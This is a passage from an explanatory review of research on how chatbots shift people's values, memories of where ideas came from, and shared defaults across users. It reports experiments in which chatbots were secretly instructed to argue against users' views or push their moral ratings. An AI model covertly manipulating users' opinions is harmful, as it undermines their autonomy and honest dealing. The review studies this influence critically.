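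The result suggests that how much people like a conversation is a poor guide to how much it shifts their views. The next experiment also suggests this, since participants' ratings of the AI did not reliably predict how much their priorities changed.

### A thinking partner that could not recommend anything

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave models even less room to persuade. Each of their 200 participants, all US adults, advised three strangers whose dilemmas came from Reddit. Each dilemma set someone's own interests against their ties to other people. In one, a man had to choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. The other two concerned a scholarship and moving out of the family home.

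Participants dealt with the first dilemma alone. Three groups of 50 then discussed the second with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, advocate any values or settle the question. Each participant had to send at least five messages or use up the ten minutes allowed. Nobody had an AI for the third dilemma.

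After writing each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people and rated how much they resembled each one on a six-point scale. Some of these people cared about success, status or independence, and others cared about tradition, security or helping people. The researchers calculated how much weight each participant gave to the first group of concerns, which are personal, relative to the second, which are social.

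A fourth group did the same tasks but, instead of having a conversation, read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the second dilemma. The main result is how much more each conversation group changed than this reading group. After the second dilemma, the extra shift toward personal concerns was 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Most of this shift came from participants giving more weight to success and status. They reported caring about other people almost as much as before.

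Everyone saw AI-written text, so the experiment measures the effect of conversation, not of AI exposure in general. Any influence that the fixed text and the conversations shared would not show up in the comparison. The conversation groups also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so extra time to think may explain some of the difference.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects a leaning in the models, since earlier audits found that commercial models favour the values of Western, educated, wealthy societies. That is possible, and participants' written advice did echo the words and ideas of their conversations. But the researchers did not check whether the models' replies focused more on personal concerns than social ones. Perhaps anyone who spends ten minutes discussing a stranger's problem starts to take that stranger's side. As with the feminism experiment,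 a group that talked to a human partner would help distinguish these explanations.

After the third dilemma, the differences from the reading group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The shift had almost disappeared within a single task, which typically took about six minutes.

Roughly a third of the narrowing came from the reading group, whose scores rose by 0.11 points between the second and third dilemmas while the conversation groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The reading group's rise might be a delayed effect of the AI text or a result of answering similar questions three times.

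### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found an effect that lasted much longer, though their chatbot did try to persuade people. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then had a five-minute chat about each of eight scenarios. For four scenarios, the researchers had told the chatbot to change the person's judgement. For the other four, a different chatbot kept the conversation neutral and non-moral.

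The persuasive chatbot argued against each person's first rating, pushing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned after 14 to 16 days, the ratings it had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the chat and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had ratings it had tried to raise, and those went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings of the scenarios with neutral chats did not change significantly.

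Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the later two ratings were not statistically significant, so the results show only that it persisted.

The choice of direction also creates a problem. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time, even without a chatbot, and people who give an unusually low one tend to go up. Here, this regression to the mean shifts ratings in the direction the chatbot was arguing. The neutral scenarios are a weak check on it because their average was already near the middle of the scale, where upward and downward drifts cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but an experiment that assigned the direction at random would be more convincing.

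The neutral chats avoided the moral question, so they didn't test non-directive advice either. They show that an unrelated conversation doesn't change moral judgements, which is unsurprising. A neutral discussion of whether the manager did wrong might still have changed people's judgements.

The effect of deliberate persuasion lasted in one experiment and that of incidental influence faded in the other, but this may be because the experiments tested people on different kinds of scenarios. Teng and colleagues asked people to judge the same scenarios again, whereas Rahman and colleagues gave them a new dilemma each time. A person might keep a changed opinion about the manager without applying it to other cases, and Rahman's participants might have shown the shift again if they had gone back to the dilemma they had discussed. The woman with the job offers falls between the two, since her second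 choice is a new decision of a familiar kind.

### Weeks of use

The best evidence on repeated exposure comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Although this version was told to persuade, its occasional comments in conversations about other things resemble an ordinary chatbot's lean more than a debate does.

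After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction the chatbot argued, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the hidden version's effect was growing.

The main reason seems to be that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the hidden version never saw it mentioned. People whose chatbot argued for basic income averaged three such conversations in eight weeks, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged fewer than two. However, people whose earlier conversations had offered more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive comments as those with the fewest chances,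 and they were no more persuaded. Short asides may therefore have little effect, even when they are frequent.

The effect may also have faded between mentions of the subject. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation that invited the subject within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one within a week, and 0.034 overall. Velez and colleagues caution that these people were not a random sample, so the pattern is only suggestive.

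A side experiment in the same study measured fading more clearly. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or instructed to present social media positively. The positive version shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101, about 60% of the original effect. Participants had discussed this subject directly and were asked about it again.

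Whether repetition builds up a lasting default depends on how much of one exposure survives until the next. Suppose each exposure adds the same amount, and a fixed share *r* of the accumulated effect remains by the time the next one arrives. The total then approaches

effect of one exposure × 1 / (1 − *r*)

If 60% of the effect remains after each interval, repeated exposure builds it to 2.5 times that of a single exposure, but if only 10% remains, repetition adds almost nothing. This is a simplification, because people may tire of a repeated message or come to trust its source more. But it shows why the same lean could matter little when people compare jobs, which most do every few years, and more in an email assistant they use every day.

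Studies of regular use have mostly measured how people feel about the AI. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came mainly from repeated exposure rather than from the model's use of personal information. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The researchers also ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI on that preference. If people consult a chatbot more often and think better of it, its leanings have more chances to influence them. But neither study measured whether users adopted the model's views on the subjects they discussed.

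No experiment here has followed people through months of ordinary advice from a non-directive model and then tested them without it. Rahman and colleagues found that the effect of one conversation faded, and Velez and colleagues tested a comment that most people saw a few times at most. Neither study covers someone who sees salary at the top of every comparison she asks for and acts on it each time. She may eventually be repeating her own past choices as much as the chatbot's answers, and that habit could continue after the original influence has faded.

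## Why do people not recognise where a view came from?

The woman with the job offers told her friend that she had always looked at money first. If she got the habit from the chatbot, she could have made this mistake in three ways, and each requires a different test to detect.

Someone who uses a chatbot to compare jobs may never realise that its tables favour salary. Researchers can test for this by showing people an output with a known slant and asking whether it is balanced. Most users of a slanted autocomplete wrongly said its suggestions were balanced.

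Or she may have seen the order without noticing that it affected her judgement. Detecting this takes an experiment that measures the effect and asks people about it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants noticed that their opinions and a chatbot's were getting closer, but they perceived much less convergence than the researchers measured.

Finally, a person may have noticed the influence at the time and since forgotten it. To detect forgetting, researchers need to record who contributed what, wait, and then ask where each item came from. Asking people to credit their sources isn't enough, because they may remember a source and not name it. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people who felt little ownership of AI-generated text still did not name the AI as its author.

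A person can make one of these mistakes without the others. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* recognised the AI's influence, but their rankings still moved. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), people who tried a tool that displays an AI's contributions knew they had been using an AI, but several had not realised how many decisions it had made for them. One was surprised by decisions the AI had made "without me explicitly stating them".

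### Explaining one's own choices

Psychologists had reasons to distrust people's explanations of their own choices long before chatbots existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

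In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various categories. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for instance, made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such tests, students gave the expected answer twice as often if they had learned the related word pairs, 20% of the time rather than 10%. The students could recall nearly all of the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

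When Nisbett and Wilson suggested that the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students agreed, but their agreement was a poor guide to the real influence. The researchers used students who had not learned a pair to estimate how many of the others it had influenced. For each answer, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by this estimate. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than had probably experienced it.

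Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by reporting what would plausibly cause them, because they don't observe the actual causes. In one experiment, they gave 152 students a harrowing passage from a John Updike novel, but removed its description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing the description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same, so reading it gave people no better idea of its effect than guessing.

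On this theory, people will recognise an AI's influence when it is easy to notice and seems like the sort of thing that would sway someone. They would therefore recognise the influence of a recommendation to take the better-paid job, but not that of the order of the rows in a table.

Some recent results suggest that people's reports of how AI influenced them can be informative, at least when the influence is an explicit recommendation or argument. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), people decided how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Participants who received a treatment recommendation from the AI were more likely than those given other kinds of advice to say that it had given them an initial plan, and that it had made them second-guess their own. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants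 who rated their own expertise lower reported more influence, and their behaviour was also more susceptible to it.

People's reports of how anchors influenced them seem less reliable. In an unpublished experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students estimated how the average student would behave in three studies, and some first learned what one student had done. This information had a huge effect on some estimates and none on others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time.

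Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. If a word pair raises the share of people giving an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of them would have given it anyway, so many of the students who said they named Tide because their mothers used it were probably right.

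Critics later objected to the statistical tests in some of this research, and one reanalysis found that people did have some access to the causes of their judgements. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy "mixed" because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental programme was continuing its work. The safest conclusion is that when people say an AI didn't influence them, as most of the autocomplete users did, their denial is weak evidence either way.

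People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson recount a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing, the policy of racially integrating schools by transporting children to other districts. High-school students gave their opinions, and a week or two later discussed the subject in groups of three who agreed with one another. A fourth student, working for the researchers, argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it.

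The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered accurately. Those who had switched from supporting busing to opposing it recalled, on average, that they had opposed it from the start. None of the participants said the discussion had changed their position. Jakesch and colleagues' autocomplete users may have revised their memories in the same way, though by much less. Asking people how much an AI changed their views would miss this kind of change, so researchers need a record of their earlier opinions.

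### How memory works out a source

Source memory is memory of where an idea came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out in detail the leading account of it, the source monitoring framework. On this account, memories carry no label recording their origin, so people infer it from what the memory contains, such as sights and sounds, the time and place, emotions, and traces of their own thinking. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers how a news story sounded but can recall no pictures, and who may conclude that it was on the radio.

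Memories of a person's own ideas usually contain more traces of mental effort and less perceptual detail than memories of things they saw or heard. People use these differences, along with what seems plausible, to judge where an idea came from. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, someone may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it matches the newspaper's politics. These inferences are right most of the time, but they fail when an idea from outside leaves the kind of memory that one's own ideas leave.

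Someone who works on a text with an AI could easily forget which ideas came from it. If a colleague suggests over lunch that a report should open with the costs, the writer may later remember the colleague's voice and the canteen. A chatbot's suggestion appears on the screen where she does all her writing, and once she pastes it into the report it looks like the rest of the text. She then rereads the sentence, changes some words and moves it up a paragraph. She now remembers plenty of her own effort and very little that marks the idea as someone else's. Clumsy or unfamiliar wording might have reminded her, but the AI wrote fluently and she has edited out whatever didn't sound like her.

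*Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that people are worse at remembering where information came from when they paid little attention at the time and when the possible sources are similar. Zindulka and colleagues cite research in which people took the ease of processing something as a sign that they had produced it themselves.

Physical effort may also lead people to mistake someone else's idea for their own. In *The Eureka Error*, Preston and Wegner had pairs of people take turns solving anagrams while doing something unrelated, such as squeezing a handgrip. People claimed more of their partner's answers when they had been exerting themselves during the problem and the effort eased as the solution appeared. The squeezing seems to have felt like the work of solving the anagram. A writer who struggles with a paragraph until an AI's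 suggestion completes it may have a similar experience, though this is an extrapolation from the anagram experiments.

### Claiming other people's ideas

Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is mistaking someone else's idea for one's own. In the classic 1989 experiment, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had people in groups of four take turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals. Each person gave four examples from each category, then tried to write down the 16 they had contributed. According to SMU, Brown's university, 75% of participants claimed at least one item that someone else in the group had offered.

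Counting everyone who made at least one error makes the forgetting sound more common than it was. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that across Brown and Murphy's experiments, people claimed others' ideas in only 3% to 9% of cases. Each person had 16 chances to make an error, so a low error rate can still mean that most people make at least one. If 8% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, the probability of making at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or about 74%. Some of the errors may also have been guesses, because Brown and Murphy required a full set of answers. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) points out that this requirement makes people write down items they aren't sure about.

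People can also mistake a computer's contributions for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The two studies used different tasks, so the computer may not have been the reason.

Improving an idea makes people much more likely to claim it as their own. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) had people think up improvements to some of a group's ideas and imagine others. A week later, people claimed more of the ideas they had improved, but imagining an idea had no such effect. Offering people money to avoid plagiarism didn't change the pattern.

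Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested whether people claim others' ideas as their own because they have improved them to suit themselves. Students in groups of four suggested new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. They then improved some of the ideas for their own use and others for use by someone over 65. In the first of two experiments, the 27 students who came back a week later claimed, on average, about 1.4 of other people's ideas from each improved set and 0.3 from an equally large set that they had left alone. The intended user made no difference, so the work of improving an idea seems to matter more than its personal relevance.

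### A week after using a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues applied this research to AI. They gave 184 people in the United States and the United Kingdom eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of one to three keywords. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini, so they used the chatbot for both the idea and the sentence, for only one of them, or for neither. When they used it for ideas, they could only paste in its words and trim them.

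About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never seen. If they remembered working on a sentence, they indicated whether they had come up with the underlying idea alone or with AI support, answered the same question about the wording, and rated their confidence. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the second session would be about remembering their ideas. These are the estimated shares of correct answers:

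| Idea | Sentence | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95% lower when people got the idea with AI and wrote it up themselves than when they did both alone. In the reverse case, with their own idea and an AI-assisted sentence, the odds were 86% lower. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

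odds = p / (1 − p)

People who worked entirely alone were right 92.4% of the time, so their odds were 0.924 / 0.076, or about 12 correct answers for each wrong one. A 95% reduction in those odds leaves about 0.6 correct answers for each wrong one, which is an accuracy of 0.6 / 1.6, or about 38%. Accuracy therefore fell by 55 percentage points, which is a large drop but not a 95% drop in correct answers. By the same calculation, the 86% reduction gives odds of about 1.7 and an accuracy of about 63%.

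People who had written up an AI-assisted idea identified its source correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. About 62% of the time they said the idea was theirs alone, so they did more than forget where it came from.

Accuracy partly recovered when people used the AI for both steps, reaching 79.3% for ideas. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that a consistent way of working supports memory. A simpler explanation is possible, because the second session showed participants only the sentences. Anyone who couldn't recall where an idea came from might have worked out who wrote the sentence and given the same answer for the idea. That would produce the pattern in the table, with correct answers when both came from the same source and wrong ones when they didn't. People's two answers about an item were so closely linked that a single statistical model of both did not fit, and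 the researchers had to analyse ideas and sentences separately.

Those separate models are meant to distinguish remembering from guessing. By their estimates, people who recognised a sentence remembered the source of its idea 39% of the time and the source of its wording 62% of the time. When people guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the idea and the AI with the wording.

People had little sense of when they were wrong about an idea's source. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 85 when they had done everything alone and 80 when they had written up an AI-assisted idea, though they were far less accurate in the second case. When AI was involved in only one of the two steps, coming up with the idea or writing it up, people's confidence about the idea's source barely predicted whether they were right.

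At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had named correctly. They overestimated by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These figures are relative, so someone who named the right source for 60% of the ideas would typically have guessed about 67%. The true overconfidence may be smaller, because the researchers' score also counted mistakes about whether a sentence was familiar, and participants may not have had those in mind.

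The 62% also needs some caution. The researchers recorded whether people had used the chatbot for an idea, not whose idea it was. Someone could have typed her own thought into the chat and pasted back a tidier version, which she would have had some right to claim. The experiment also didn't include a human partner. Perfect and Stark's students also claimed ideas they had worked on, so the effect may come from developing anyone's suggestion and have little to do with AI.

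People also made the opposite mistake. When they had thought of an idea alone and then used the AI to write the sentence, they credited the AI with a part in the idea 36% of the time. Hollins and colleagues found errors in both directions between human partners. In one of their experiments, 19 people tried to recall examples of fruit, furniture and other categories that they and a partner had named a week earlier. They credited 17.2% of their own items to the partner and 22.1% of the partner's to themselves, a difference that was not statistically significant. People's memory of where ideas came from is therefore unreliable, but not consistently in their own favour. Some people who believe a habit came from a chatbot will have had it all along.

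### Does a forgotten source change later choices?

Zindulka and colleagues didn't test whether people later used the ideas they had misattributed. A participant could wrongly believe she came up with a tax on plastic bottles and never think about it again. The woman with the job offers could also remember that a chatbot had put salary first, and keep comparing salaries because that seemed sensible.

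Perfect and Stark measured both false ownership and later use in the same people, although without an AI. After recalling their own ideas, the students had to think of new uses for the brick and the other objects, avoiding everything from the first session. They sometimes repeated old ideas anyway. Improving an idea made students much more likely to claim it as their own, but no more likely to repeat it. In the first experiment, the ideas they repeated most were those they had left alone.

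Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, found different causes for two errors, repeating a partner's idea as a new one and remembering a partner's idea as one's own. A partner's claim to be an expert on the topic affected only the first error, while improving the ideas affected only the second. If AI advice works the same way, how much people trust a chatbot could affect whether they reuse its suggestions, and how much they edit its text could affect whether they remember that the suggestions came from the chatbot.

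However, that separation may not hold in ordinary decisions. The students were told to avoid old ideas, so anything that made an idea easier to recognise helped them leave it out. A person comparing two jobs has no such instruction, and having worked on an idea might make it come to mind sooner and seem more worth using.

A more direct test would have people develop suggestions with a chatbot, make a related choice alone some weeks later, and then say where each idea came from. The question about sources would come last because asking it earlier could change the choice. Even if people more often followed the chatbot's ideas when they mistook them for their own, forgetting the source might not be the cause, since people may both adopt and claim the ideas they like best. To test whether forgetting matters, researchers could remind a randomly chosen half of the participants of the true sources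 just before the choice. If the reminder made no difference, forgetting would not explain why the influence lasted.

Warnings about bias failed in the autocomplete experiments, so such a reminder might well make little difference. Forgetting the source could matter more when it turns out to be wrong. If the woman learned that her chatbot had been leaving bonuses out of its salary figures, she could recheck the decisions she remembered basing on its tables, but she would have no reason to re-examine a habit she thought she had always had.

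## Do users of the same models end up with the same defaults?

A small shift in one person's judgement hardly matters, but the same shift in a great many people can. Suppose 1,000 job-seekers each estimate what a certain post pays. The true figure is $50,000. A typical person is off by $10,000, some too high and some too low, and nobody's error depends on anybody else's. Most of the errors cancel out in the average, which will typically be off by only

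10,000 / √1,000 ≈ $316

Now suppose they all ask the same AI before answering. It estimates $52,500, which is closer to the truth than most of their own guesses, and each person moves 40% of the way toward it. Everyone's final estimate contains 60% of their own error and 40% of the AI's. The typical individual error falls from $10,000 to about $6,100. But the AI's error adds $1,000 to every estimate, so averaging can't cancel it. The average is now off by about $1,000, three times as much as before.

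Using the AI makes each person more accurate but the group less accurate, which is the worry behind "algorithmic monoculture". Asking more people doesn't help. The average from a million independent job-seekers would be off by about $10, but the average from a million who had asked the AI would still be off by $1,000.

The job-seekers all moved toward one number, so any two of their estimates are also now 40% closer together. This is homogenisation, a fall in the differences between people's words, ideas or choices. A shared error can occur without it. If the AI had led everyone to add $1,000 to their own figure, the average would be just as wrong, but people would differ as much as before. Rahman and colleagues found something like this with values. Users of three chatbots shifted in the same direction but did not detectably converge.

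### How alike are the models?

Different models often make the same mistakes, so people's errors cancel out less than they would if the models' faults were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on existing sets of multiple-choice questions. In a set that 71 models had answered, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Someone who checks one leading chatbot against another may therefore get a less independent second opinion than she expects.

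Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would often choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one expects independent models to behave, for example on whether the comparison accounts for differences in question difficulty.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Under the usual formula for averaging equally good sources, *k* sources with correlation *r* are worth this many independent ones:

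*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For three sources and a correlation of 0.77, that is about 1.2 (Spiro puts it at 1.3). But the correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance are both off by 0.5 in the same direction, whatever happens. Even forecasters who share no sources would have correlated errors on this measure. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

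Kim and colleagues also simulated what shared errors could do to job applicants. Each firm in the simulation used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% had none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, and good human recruiters would have rejected them too. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that shared rankings can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those with several offers can take the job they like best. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rate as weak gets no interview at any firm.

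### From ChatGPT to podcasts

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, most famously "delve", much more than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for those words in speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's sentence. They have since expanded the study to 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. They kept only conversations that a classifier rated as spontaneous, to exclude people reading scripts that an AI might have written.

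The researchers had GPT models polish texts written by people, and scored each word by how much more common it became. To estimate how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, they then built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour. They chose weights that made the mix's frequency match the word's in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any gap between the two after the release is their estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

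In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more frequent than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release. The gap was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result was not quite statistically significant, and "delve" did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 rose relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly fell. The rise disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, so these words were not already becoming more common.

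People then began saying "delve" less. In the last six months of the data, its use was 15% below its control in science and technology, and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoided the word once it had become known as a sign of AI. If so, people can drop a default, and even overcorrect, when they learn where it came from. But OpenAI's later models also used "delve" less than people do, which could also explain the decline. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed elevated, perhaps because fewer people associate these words with chatbots.

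The podcasts can't show whether speakers picked up a word from ChatGPT or from each other. In an experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly stuck to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed the chatbot's pattern.

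People copy each other's words in conversation about as much as they copy a chatbot's, but one model can supply the same word to millions of people, far more than any one person talks to. The experiment tested words that mean nearly the same thing, so choosing one, such as "mug", doesn't commit anyone to an opinion. People might adopt a chatbot's order of priorities in the same way, but showing this would require separate evidence.

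### Writing and ideas

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half had autocomplete from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell the model to favour American culture, but its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas.

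Software scored how similar the texts were in meaning. An Indian and an American text on the same subject scored 0.48 on average when people wrote alone and 0.54 when both had the AI. Texts from the same country also became more alike. The AI brought Indian writers closer to unaided Americans than it brought American writers to unaided Indians, although both effects were small. A program that predicted a writer's country from the leave emails was right 83% of the time without AI and 60% with it. In the second case, predicting "India" every time would have been right 55% of the time.

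The AI had a clearer effect on how people described their choices than on what they chose. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without the AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while another using the AI wrote about family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". But the share of Indian participants who chose Christmas as their favourite festival was nearly the same without the AI (12.5%) as with it (13.9%). The share who named an Indian public figure was 54% without the AI and 44% with it, but the groups had only 24 and 36 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

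On average, the AI supplied about half the characters in the Indian participants' texts, so much of the added similarity could be the AI's own wording. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask anyone to write again without the AI.

Doshi and Hauser found a similar effect in fiction in 2024. As Rahman and colleagues summarise the experiment, stories that people wrote with AI ideas resembled one another more than stories written without them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list it among studies in which AI can improve the quality or novelty of one person's work while reducing the variety across people. As in the salary example, each person has a good reason to use the AI, and the loss of variety becomes apparent only when someone reads the stories together.

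Using a variety of models might prevent this if the models had different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models and reported on 25 of them in detail. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

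Much of the apparent agreement in those scores comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues give a much lower score, 0.1 to 0.2, for randomly paired answers, but most of those respond to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to one request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. A metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express different ideas, yet such pairs typically score about 0.7. Some agreement remains, since pairs of answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas.

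Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. The figure was 90.2% among 43 models from the original study. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested, so these figures are close to a worst case.

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody knows how often a random group of people would do so today if asked for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to answer three requests of this kind, but discarded the results because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

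Changing the prompt makes the answers somewhat more varied. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. But the number of different ideas did not reliably increase, and most people who want a metaphor won't think to ask that way.

### The tools a coding assistant picks

Software is a good place to look for shared decisions, because a program has to name the tools it uses. Programmers build on libraries (packages of ready-made code), and a choice of library or programming language can last for years. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models programming tasks without saying which tools to use. When the task was to start a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, an established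 library, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer one that was gaining users faster. The models also used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it.

Python is easy to write but slow to run, so the researchers also chose five projects for which it is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must react quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model ever used Rust, a fast language that suits such work. But when the researchers asked the models to recommend a language for the same projects, their first recommendation matched the language they mostly used in only 7 of the 40 cases. A user who asked for a program would probably have got Python, even though the model would have suggested other languages if asked for advice.

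Those models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. In 2026, Amplifying, a company that tracks which products coding assistants choose, sent 2,430 open-ended requests to Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude's most common main pick, at 12%, was to write its own code instead of using a product. For some tasks, though, it nearly always chose the same product. Amplifying's *Tech Directory* records that Claude picked Stripe for 91.4% of payment systems and GitHub Actions for 93.8% of systems that test and release code automatically.

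Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that both figures were 100% for the newer model Fable, and that the share of custom code had risen to 21.4%. Even custom code can include a recommendation. All 16 times Fable wrote its own cache, a store for frequently used data, it left a note naming the product Redis as the replacement. But the most common pick changed with the project's other tools in 13 of the 20 categories, so developers working on different kinds of project will often get different defaults.

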